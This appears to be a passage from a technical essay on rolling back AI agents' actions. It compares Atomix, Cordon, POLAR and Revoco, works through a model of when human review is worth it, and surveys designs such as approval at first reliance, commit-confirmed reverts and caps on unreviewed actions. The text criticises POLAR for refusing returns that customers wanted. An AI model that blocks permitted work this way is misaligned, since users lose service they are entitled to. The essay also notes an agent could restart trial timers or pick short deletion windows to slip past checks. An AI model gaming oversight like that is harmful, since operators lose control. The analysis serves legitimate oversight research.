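Because Atomix makes reservations immediately, the hotel and the car rental firm see them before the transaction commits. Suppose the rental firm has no van at the airport and sends a driver to fetch one from another town. The flight booking then fails, and Atomix cancels the van reservation, but the firm has already paid the driver and has a van in the wrong place.

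Atomix would count this as a success because it tags an aborted effect as "clean" if the compensation worked, and the cancellation did work. The operator would therefore see no sign of what Trofimov and Novikov call phantom compensation. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see reversible effects early, and accept this so that Atomix can work with existing, unmodified services.

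An operator could label the reservations irreversible, so that Atomix holds them along with the email. The rental firm would then see nothing until the whole trip was settled. But the agent would learn only that its requests were queued, and might plan the trip around a hotel that turns out to be full. This wouldn't work at all for a negotiation, because the agent would need replies to continue.

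Once a transaction commits, Atomix stops protecting its effects and treats even reversible ones as final. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that a transaction cover one phase of an agent's work rather than an entire long job, so most transactions presumably last seconds or minutes. That is long enough to catch a failed flight booking, but the agent's edit that drops flat numbers from addresses would have committed long before a customer complained about a missing parcel.

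### Cordon's condition for committing

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, hold back more than Atomix does. Their system makes an agent's changes to files in a separate working copy, which the agent can read but nobody outside the task can see. Messages, network requests and other external effects go into an outbox. Cordon commits a task only if:

- the task as a whole is consistent with what the user currently wants, what the agent currently has authority to do, and the operator's policies;
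- every external effect is still in the outbox; and
- Cordon can still restore all the local files that the task changed or deleted.

The last two conditions test whether the task is still reversible at the moment of commitment, which a label assigned beforehand can't do. They stop holding soon after commit, when Cordon releases the outbox. After that, Cordon can only record the external effects and help the operator compensate for them.

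The first condition applies to the whole task because harmless steps can add up to a harmful one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, and drafts a message to the team's chat channel. Reading logs and messaging colleagues are routine, but the message might reveal the key. Cordon tracks which results went into the message and can stop it before it leaves the outbox.

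The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows they had designed to end in a harmful effect. An unprotected agent caused the effect in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. These results show that the design works on the kinds of risk it targets, such as leaked secrets and mass deletions, but they are weak evidence about mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for. Cordon didn't noticeably reduce success on two sets of ordinary tasks. When the test setup approved every request, the average time for a risky workflow rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval.

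Cordon also restored local files more completely than Git. In 15 trials, an agent took a bad step, the system rolled it back, and a test checked whether work could continue. Cordon passed all 15, while Git's ordinary restore command passed none because it left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding a command to delete those files raised Git's score to 12, and the other three trials failed because Git hadn't restored the files' permissions. Nobody else edited the files between the bad step and the rollback, so these trials don't cover the situation that caused lost work in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

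The reasons for an effect may lapse while it is delayed. Suppose a manager approves a discount on a jacket at 10 a.m., the shop sells its last one at noon, and the offer leaves the outbox at 4 p.m. Cordon partly addresses this by using *current* intent, authority and policy. Ding and colleagues describe a more direct remedy called State Witness, which rechecks an approved action's preconditions immediately before the action runs and blocks it if they no longer hold. Rechecking matters more the longer an operator chooses to hold effects.

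### How POLAR scores a way back

POLAR doesn't delay calls. Before a call that would change something, it searches for a sequence of tools that could reverse the change, and refuses the call if it finds none that is good enough. A person, called the curator, writes down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed. Kang and colleagues turn these notes into scores between 0 and 1:

| Way back | Score for the step |
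|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action exactly | The curator's confidence in the note |
| The action can be undone while some condition holds | The curator's confidence if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates at a cost | The curator's confidence × (1 − the weight of the loss) |
| The action uses something up for good or reaches an outside party | 0 |

The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step. Suppose an agent wants to change a passenger's baggage and then move the passenger to another flight. The baggage change can be undone under a condition that currently holds, and the curator's confidence is 0.99, so it scores 0.99. The flight change can be compensated for by booking the old flight again and paying the difference in fare. If the curator's confidence is 0.95 and the loss has a weight of 0.1, this step scores

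0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855.

The sequence therefore scores 0.855, above the threshold of 0.80, so POLAR allows it. If the agent also had to email the passenger a voucher, that step would score 0 and so would the whole sequence.

Scoring a sequence by its weakest step means that many harmless actions can't offset the low score of one irreversible action. But it ignores how small losses add up. Ten steps that each score 0.81 get the same overall score as one, although the operator would have to pay ten cancellation fees to reverse them. If the scores were independent chances of a successful undo, the chance that all ten worked would be about 12%.

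POLAR improved results in 8 of 18 pairings of a model with a type of task, and retail tasks account for much of this mixed record. On retail tasks, it lowered the average reward for five of the six models, most of all for gpt-oss-120B, whose reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR blocked this model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times and to exchange them 103 times, because the curator had marked those tools as reaching an outside party. Many of these customers had probably asked for the return or exchange. A user may want an action that is hard to reverse, so asking the user is better than refusing outright.

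It's also unclear whether the scores helped. On airline tasks with the model Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues tried a version of POLAR that accepted only exact reversals. No airline tool has an exact reversal, so this version refused nearly every change. It raised task reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in a separate run. The benefit may have come from stopping a weak model from changing things. Task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody labeled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

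POLAR scores a call once, before the call runs. Suppose it allows a seat change because the passenger's old seat is still free, and another passenger takes that seat an hour later. The same search would now give the seat change a score of 0, but POLAR doesn't repeat the search for past actions. Doing so would take fairly little extra computation, since POLAR already rebuilds its picture of the database at every turn of the conversation. An operator could then get a warning when an earlier action's score drops below the threshold. The warning would cover only changes that appear in the database, so it wouldn't reflect a traveller's arrangement to meet someone in the next seat.

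### Undoing an action after the agent's authority has lapsed

Rollback is still rare in research on long-running agents. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works in June 2026 and found that only 27, about 6%, offered any way to roll something back, while 269 dealt with how an agent retrieves stored information. The share with rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% among works from 2026.

The 27 works cover three different abilities: correcting what an agent has stored in its own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Ding and colleagues think 27 is almost certainly too high for external effects alone. They also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeds after an agent's stored information goes wrong, or what resources it requires. Their collection focuses on agents' memory and isn't exhaustive, so we can't infer from the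 6% how many agents in use have an undo.

The survey also points out that an undo is itself an action, and that somebody must have the authority to take it. A search for a technical way to undo something can miss this problem. Suppose a traveller gives an agent access to a hotel account for one week, and the agent books the wrong dates in December. When the traveller notices two weeks later, the hotel would still cancel free of charge, but the agent can no longer log in. The traveller can cancel by hand if they know which account the agent used and what else it booked there.

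Extending the agent's access until December would keep the undo available, but it would also let the agent make new bookings, which the one-week limit was meant to prevent. Permission only to cancel this reservation would be safer, if the hotel's system could issue it. Restoring a snapshot, on the other hand, may bring back a permission that the user has since withdrawn. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether an agent system can undo an action after the authority behind it has lapsed.

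## Approval rules that take the loss of reversibility into account

An approval rule can account for the loss of reversibility over time by estimating whether somebody will probably notice a mistaken action before something prevents it from being undone. The small model below illustrates this estimate with invented numbers and crude assumptions. It shows which quantities matter and how quickly a late review loses its value.

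### A race between detection and dependents

An online shop's agent edits a shared price list, which staff and other programs read, and some of the edits are wrong. Write λ for the rate per day at which somebody notices a given mistake. Write μ for the rate at which a blocking dependent arrives, meaning one that rules out a clean undo, such as a customer's order at the wrong price. If both rates stay constant and neither event affects the other, detection takes 1/λ days on average and the dependent takes 1/μ days. The chance that the dependent arrives first is

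μ / (λ + μ)

Suppose a mistake takes 2 days on average to detect, and a blocking dependent takes 6 days on average to appear. Then λ is 1/2 and μ is 1/6, so detection is three times as likely to come first. The shop can no longer undo 25% of its mistakes by the time it detects them.

Now suppose somebody reviews each edit *T* days after the agent makes it, and catches every mistake that nobody has noticed yet. The shop loses the undo only if a dependent arrives before both detection and the review, which has a chance of

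μ / (λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)*T*))

Here e^(−(λ + μ)*T*) is the chance that neither event has happened by time *T*. A review after one day lowers the 25% to about 12%, and one after four hours lowers it to about 3%.

Reviewers miss some mistakes. If the review catches only a share *c* of the remaining mistakes, the exponential term is multiplied by *c*. The last column below uses *c* = 60%.

| Time of review | Undo lost first, perfect reviewer | Undo lost first, reviewer who catches 60% |
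|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 0% | 10% |
| After 4 hours | 3% | 12% |
| After 1 day | 12% | 17% |
| After 3 days | 22% | 23% |
| Never | 25% | 25% |

The top row shows an ordinary approval gate. When the reviewer is fallible, reviewing the edit four hours later is almost as good as approving it beforehand, and the agent doesn't have to wait. The reviewer may even do better afterwards, because they can see what the edit did.

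For slow repairs, like the two days at PocketOS, an operator should add the repair time to the detection delay.

### When asking is worth its price

A request for approval takes up a reviewer's time and may hold up the agent. It is worth making when

share of mistakes the reviewer catches × expected loss per edit > price of asking

The expected loss from an edit is the chance that it is wrong, times the chance that the shop can no longer undo it by the time the mistake is found, times the cost if it can't. (This leaves out the smaller cost of undoing a mistake in time.) Suppose 2% of the price edits are wrong, the shop finds 25% of those too late to undo them, and each of these costs $2,000. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 0.25 × $2,000 = $10 per edit. A reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes saves $6 of that, so if a review costs $2, the shop should ask for one.

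A fixed label leads to the opposite decision. The price list is a file under version control, and one command restores the old version, so the edit is labeled "reversible" and skips the approval gate. This amounts to assuming that there is no chance of losing the ability to undo the edit.

The agent also keeps working notes in another file with the same label. If it takes 200 days on average before anyone relies on an entry, the shop loses the ability to undo a mistake before catching it about 1% of the time. Even at the same cost per mistake, approval would save only about 24 cents, so the rule allows the edit without approval, as the label does.

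The rule also gives a deadline for reviewing the price list afterwards. The $6 saving shrinks to $5.37 if the review comes after four hours, $3.08 after one day and 81 cents after three days. A review costs $2, so it is worth doing only within about 1.6 days. If making the agent wait at a gate costs more than 63 cents, the four-hour review is the better choice.

### Where constant rates mislead

Constant rates imply that a mistake nobody has noticed for a month is as likely to be noticed tomorrow as one made today. In practice, tests catch some mistakes within minutes, while others stay hidden until a customer complains. Suppose half of the shop's mistakes take 0.1 days to notice on average and the other half take 3.9 days. The average is still 2 days, but a dependent arrives before the mistake is noticed in under 2% of the quick half and 39% of the slow half. Overall, that is about 21% of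 mistakes, close to the model's 25%, but nearly all the losses come from mistakes that the tests don't catch.

The number of things that depend on an action doesn't grow at a steady rate. If an invoicing program reads the price list at 2 a.m. every night, a mistake made in the list at 5 p.m. is easy to undo for nine hours. A review at any point before 2 a.m. can prevent all the wrong invoices, but a later one is too late for that night's. *Revoco*, an open-source project for undoing agents' actions, describes similar cut-offs in business software: an employer can rescind a change to a worker's record until payroll runs, and an accountant can reverse a posting while the accounting period is open.

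Colleagues start to build on a change after it is merged, and some changes are merged much faster than others. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examined agents' pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Of the pull requests that projects merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours, so an average merge time would describe neither group.

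The two events can also affect each other. The first colleague to use a faulty price may notice the error, in which case it is detected as soon as someone depends on the price.

Nobody appears to have published field data on how long agents' mistakes go unnoticed. An operator can estimate λ from its own incident records, but those leave out mistakes nobody has found yet, so they will make detection look faster than it is.

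### Review queues and the case for quick review

In the model, a perfect review within four hours leaves only a 3% chance that an action can no longer be undone. This partly supports the objection that prompt review makes the problem too small to justify time-dependent rules, but reviewers would have to keep up that pace.

If agents produce 120 changes a day and people review 100, oldest first, the backlog grows by 20 changes a day. That is a fifth of a day's reviewing, so the wait for a new change grows by 0.2 days each day. The wait reaches a full day after five days. After about eight days it passes 1.6 days, and reviewing a price edit then costs the shop more than it saves.

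If reviewers took the newest changes first, they would review 100 of each day's changes promptly and never review the other 20. That is better than reviewing every change too late, but it would be better still to skip the changes with the smallest expected loss.

Recent data suggest that such shortfalls are common in software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the code in each change grew by 105.9% in a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Some large groups at Meta have thousands of changes awaiting review, according to Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*

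LinearB's *AI in software development*, which covers 8.1 million pull requests, reports that those by AI agents waited 17.6 hours for review, compared with 3.4 hours for unassisted work. LinearB sells tools for managing this kind of work, so it has an interest in the problem. In the model, a perfect review after 17.6 hours still leaves a 10% chance that the action can no longer be undone, compared with 2% after 3.4 hours.

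These waits mostly come before a merge, though, at an approval gate. Colleagues rarely build on unmerged code, so the queue mainly delays work and does little to make it irreversible. The loss of reversibility becomes a problem when the same busy people also have to check actions that have already taken effect. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of over 100,000 developers, found that using AI tools raised the number of recorded code changes by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Much of agents' code may therefore reach outside users slowly, or never.

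Evidence from public repositories is more reassuring. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month studied. The share of agents' pull requests merged without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the human rate of about 14%. Projects also seem to choose which changes to merge without review, since those that merged some unreviewed did so far more often for agents' tests (69%) than for their bug fixes (25%).

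Agents can also help with reviewing. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code the agents wrote themselves. This may not shorten the queue much. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. An agent reviewing its own work may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused a mistake, and so catch a smaller share of mistakes.

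### Designs that allow for time

Operators can change the outcome of the race in several ways, each of which requires different information.

| Design | What it changes | What the operator has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Review deadline | Gets a reviewer to look before the undo window closes | When each window closes |
| Approval at first reliance | Holds the action until just before others can use its effect | The step that gives others access |
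| Revert unless confirmed | Undoes a change that nobody has vouched for | Confirmations, and anyone else's later changes |
| Waiting period before deletion | Keeps the undo available and brings dependents to light | Attempts to use what is about to disappear |
| Cap on unreviewed actions | Limits the queue and the total possible loss | Which actions await review, and what each could cost |
| Recovery drills | Find out when an undo has stopped working | The result of a real undo on a test copy |

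### Review deadlines and approval at first reliance

A review deadline works best when the undo's expiry time is recorded, as it is for payments. Revoco's software lists past actions and shows how long remains until the first undo window closes. In its sample output, that window closes in four minutes. Three of the five listed actions can still be undone, one never could be, and one has a recorded undo that can't run. A reviewer with limited time can use such a list to review the most urgent actions first, which is better than starting with the oldest.

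The operator also has to decide what happens when nobody reviews in time. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a timer that passes an unanswered request to a second reviewer and finally, in most cases, blocks the action. Blocking only works before the action runs. After that, the operator has to either extend the window for undoing it, for example by keeping a backup longer, or undo it without a review. A deadline also doesn't stop dependents from appearing before it passes. For example, a package with a 72-hour deletion window may gain a dependent in the first hour.

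An operator can let the agent prepare something that nobody else can use yet, and require approval for the step that makes it usable, so that nothing depends on it before it is approved. In an example from Revoco's documentation, an agent can *park* a journal entry in the accounting software SAP, which saves it without posting it to the accounts, and a person then posts it. Deleting a parked entry undoes it exactly, while reversing a posted one leaves two documents in the ledger. *Commit the Configuration*, from the network equipment maker Juniper, describes a similar division, with one command that checks and prepares a configuration change and another that activates it.

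This resembles Atomix's treatment of emails, except that a person makes the decision. The approval request comes where it matters most, and no estimate of μ is needed because no dependents can arrive earlier. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) supports this placement by arguing that an undo should be described by its consequences. Reverting a local file doesn't retract a release, so approval should be required at the release.

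The design fails if others can reach the effect another way. For example, a colleague who can read parked entries might plan next month's spending around one. Approval can also cover more than the approver reviewed. When several people edit a shared configuration on a Juniper device, one person's commit activates everyone's changes, so a person who approves one edit may also activate an agent's unfinished work. Juniper offers private and exclusive editing modes to prevent this.

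### Changes that revert unless confirmed

A wrong setting on a distant router can cut the connection that a network engineer needs to correct it. Juniper's "commit confirmed" command addresses this by activating a new configuration for a trial period, 10 minutes by default. If the engineer can still reach the device and everything works, they confirm the change. If they don't confirm it in time, the device restores the previous configuration and notifies everyone who is logged in.

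With this mechanism, a change is undone by default unless it is confirmed. If an agent made its changes this way, a mistake that nobody looked at would last minutes, and it would be undone while few things depended on it. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011) defines a standard version of the mechanism for equipment from any maker. The device also restores the old configuration if it reboots before the change is confirmed. It does the same if the connection that made the change closes, unless the user has asked for the trial to continue after the connection closes.

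But the automatic revert can destroy later work. Say an agent makes a trial change at 10:00, and a colleague working through another connection blocks an attacker's address at 10:04. Nobody confirms the agent's change, so at 10:10 the device returns to its configuration from before 10:00, and the attacker can get in again. Enns warns that other people's changes can be "inadvertently altered or removed", and strongly suggests locking the configuration first. A lock prevents this loss by stopping the colleague from making the change at all. Most teams can accept being locked out for 10 minutes, but not for the week it might take somebody to notice a wrong price.

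A longer trial therefore needs a more careful undo than restoring the whole configuration. Waghmare and Sufi's guarded restore would suit this case because it reverts automatically if nobody else has changed the state, and otherwise asks a person.

The timer can also fail because, under the standard, a second trial change made before the first one expires restarts it. An agent that makes a trial change every nine minutes could keep an unconfirmed mistake in place all day, while more things come to depend on it. A separate limit on the total time that changes can stay unconfirmed would prevent this.

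People also forget to confirm good changes. On a network operators' mailing list, one engineer complained that Juniper's terminal beeps only after it has discarded the unconfirmed changes. DeLong (2022), in *junos config commit question*, replied that the command "rollback 1" restores them, because the device records the trial and the revert as separate versions. Any automatic undo should be this easy to reverse.

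Undoing an action can be unsafe. Revoco's documentation gives the example of restoring a deleted user account. If someone deleted the account because an attacker had taken it over, restoring it lets the attacker back in. Revoco therefore requires a person to confirm every restoration of a deleted account.

It also matters who confirms the change, because an agent that confirms its own work can show that the router still responds, but not that the change was what its operator wanted.

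### Waiting periods that expose dependents

AWS's Key Management Service holds the keys that customers use to encrypt data. Deleting a key normally makes everything encrypted with it permanently unreadable. AWS therefore delays the deletion by 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default, and customers can cancel it during that time.

The key stops working as soon as the waiting period begins. A program that still needs it gets an error while the operator can still restore the key, and the operator can set an alarm for attempts to use it. The waiting period therefore both delays the loss and shows which programs depend on the key. It also raises λ, because a mistaken deletion now causes visible failures. The drawback is that some of the harm, such as a program that stops working, comes earlier.

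The method misses anything that depends on the key but doesn't need it during the wait. If the shop decrypts an archive once every 90 days, a 30-day wait has a one-in-three chance of including that date, and a 7-day wait has about an 8% chance. AWS keeps no record of what a customer encrypted with a key, so nobody can look up the archive. A program may also have used the key earlier to unlock a second key, which it keeps in memory. That program will keep working until it needs the first key again.

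Some dependents never cause an alarm. Some KMS keys consist of a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and a private key, which decrypts them. Outsiders with a copy of the public key can keep encrypting during the wait and after the deletion without getting an error, but nobody will be able to read the results. AWS suggests disabling a key instead of deleting it when the customer is unsure.

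An agent that schedules a deletion also chooses the length of the wait. According to AWS's *API ScheduleKeyDeletion*, an operator can restrict which waiting periods a caller may choose, and so stop an agent from choosing a seven-day wait just to finish its task sooner.

### Caps on unreviewed actions

A cap makes an agent pause when too much of its work is unreviewed. If the shop's agents must pause when 50 changes are waiting, and people review 100 a day, oldest first, no change waits more than half a day. The agents then make 100 changes a day instead of 120, but the review delay stops growing. The fixed loss of output is also easier to see and to argue about than a growing delay.

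A limit on the number of unreviewed changes treats a price edit like an edit to the agent's notes, so it makes more sense to limit their total expected loss. If the expected loss is $10 for each unreviewed price edit and about 40 cents for each unreviewed edit to the notes, a $500 limit allows 50 price edits or about 1,250 edits to the notes. Once an edit is reviewed, its expected loss no longer counts toward the limit.

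Existing designs cap irreversible actions. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposed an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each tool gets a score between 0 and 1, and the agent must pause for a person's authorisation when the total reaches a limit. Revoco scores each action instead, because a deleted file can be recovered only if the storage keeps old versions. In its test, an agent attempted six irreversible bank transfers, with a human reviewer who approved everything. Four went through when the software only looked for suspicious patterns, and one or two went through under a cap, depending on its size.

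However, Revoco doesn't count reversible actions toward its cap, so an agent could make a thousand price edits without reaching it, even though the shop may be unable to undo some of them by the time anyone reviews them.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) propose a rule that comes closer to taking the loss of reversibility into account. They assign each action a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after all attempts at recovery. They simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company that could tolerate $250,000 of such losses, with a price alert that prompted all the agents to buy at once. Checks on individual orders approved every purchase, and losses averaged 2.4 times the limit. A cap shared by all the agents kept losses within the limit in all 300 runs.

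The cap failed when recovery became harder after the researchers had set the charges. In one version, the alert also cut the share of money that the company could recover from 75% to 25%, as could happen if every buyer tried to cancel with the same supplier. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, with no sign of a problem in the running total. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the system detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps in a rush lasting 50, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs. The researchers chose the numbers in these simulations, but the results show that a cap based on outdated charges has the same weakness as a fixed label. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler think the main unsolved problem is how to set charges that account for such connections.

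### Recovery drills

Revoco's documentation calls reversibility a "perishable asset" that an operator has to retest from time to time. The software does this with drills, which run the real action on a disposable test object, run the undo, and compare the object with its original state. If the latest drill failed or is too old, the software stops treating the action as reversible, and the operator's rules can then send it to a person. Drill results never make an action's reversibility label more lenient.

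The software repeats a drill when 80% of its validity period has passed, which is day 24 for a result that is valid for 30 days. Time when the system is switched off also counts, because another program might update during an outage and break an undo.

Drills can show that a means of recovery has stopped working, perhaps because an interface has changed or a permission has been withdrawn. They reveal little about dependents, since a disposable test object has no customers and no colleagues who edit it. They can also miss lost work unless the operator adds a harmless change before the undo. In Waghmare and Sufi's database test, a comparison with the original state missed lost work. A passed drill also doesn't show that the backup of last Tuesday's data still exists.

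Revoco is a small working example. Its developer has written undo instructions for eight groups of tools but has tested only one group, which covers files, Git and similar tools on a programmer's computer. All 11 undos in that group that a drill could test worked. The instructions for SAP and the other business systems come from vendors' documentation and have never run on a live system. The project had no stars on GitHub, which hosts it, so there is no sign yet that other people use it.

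### Worst-case labels, careless approval and unseen dependents

Labeling every action by its worst later state would be much simpler. Nobody would have to estimate rates or update deadlines, and the label would never be too lenient.

Worst-case labels reduce the useful work that an agent can do alone. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, basing charges on how much the company could recover allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a cap that treated every purchase as a total loss, but only 1.2 times as much when the purchases were more alike. Worst-case labels are thus a reasonable choice when an operator's actions are few or similar, but a restrictive one when they vary widely. Charging more than the worst case is more restrictive still. When the simulation charged four times the correct amount, or about twice the price of each purchase, agents could carry out only 5% of the proposed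 purchases by value.

Another objection is that a time-dependent rule will produce more prompts, which leads to the careless approval already seen among Claude Code's users.

The cost rule can account for this because it includes the share of mistakes that the reviewer catches. The price edit has an expected loss of $10 and asking costs $2, so approval is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of mistakes. If extra prompts lowered the share from 60% to 15%, the shop should stop asking about price edits, and every other approval would have lost value too. An operator who adds a prompt should include that lost value in the prompt's cost.

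These rules may add few prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate to recordings of agents' work and found that it added nine approval points across 1,209 harmless runs. It also stopped the relevant action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular call, compared with 18 for a rule that only separates reading from writing. But their gate lets restorable edits through. A rule that accounts for edits becoming harder to reverse over time would stop some of those, so it would require approval more often. Most of the designs above avoid some of these extra prompts by moving the decision to a scheduled review or to a single point of release.

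AWS describes standing approvals, which let an agent repeat a narrow type of action after a person has approved it once. It advises operators to require reconfirmation of the riskier ones at set intervals, or not to allow them at all. An exemption for reversible actions could expire in the same way, and renewal would be a good time to check whether anyone has started to depend on the results.

The hardest objection to answer is that operators often can't see dependents. Nobody can measure how soon a competitor reacts to a price or a supplier buys cardboard, so any estimate of μ is partly a guess.

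A rough guess can be enough for a decision. If blocking dependents of the price list take an average of 18 days to appear instead of 6, the chance of losing the undo falls from 25% to 10%, and approval saves $2.40. If they take 2 days, the chance rises to 50% and the saving to $12. The shop should ask for approval in either case, so an error by a factor of three in either direction doesn't matter. It would matter for an edit with a lower cost per mistake, and an operator can check whether it does by trying both values.

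When the operator can't even roughly guess how soon a dependent will arrive, as with an offer that strangers can read, the operator should assume that one arrives immediately. The chance of losing the ability to undo the action is then 100%, so a review afterwards saves nothing, while approval beforehand saves up to $24 if the shop's other numbers stay the same. For that action, the rule leads to the same decision as a worst-case label, but the agent's notes still don't need prior approval.
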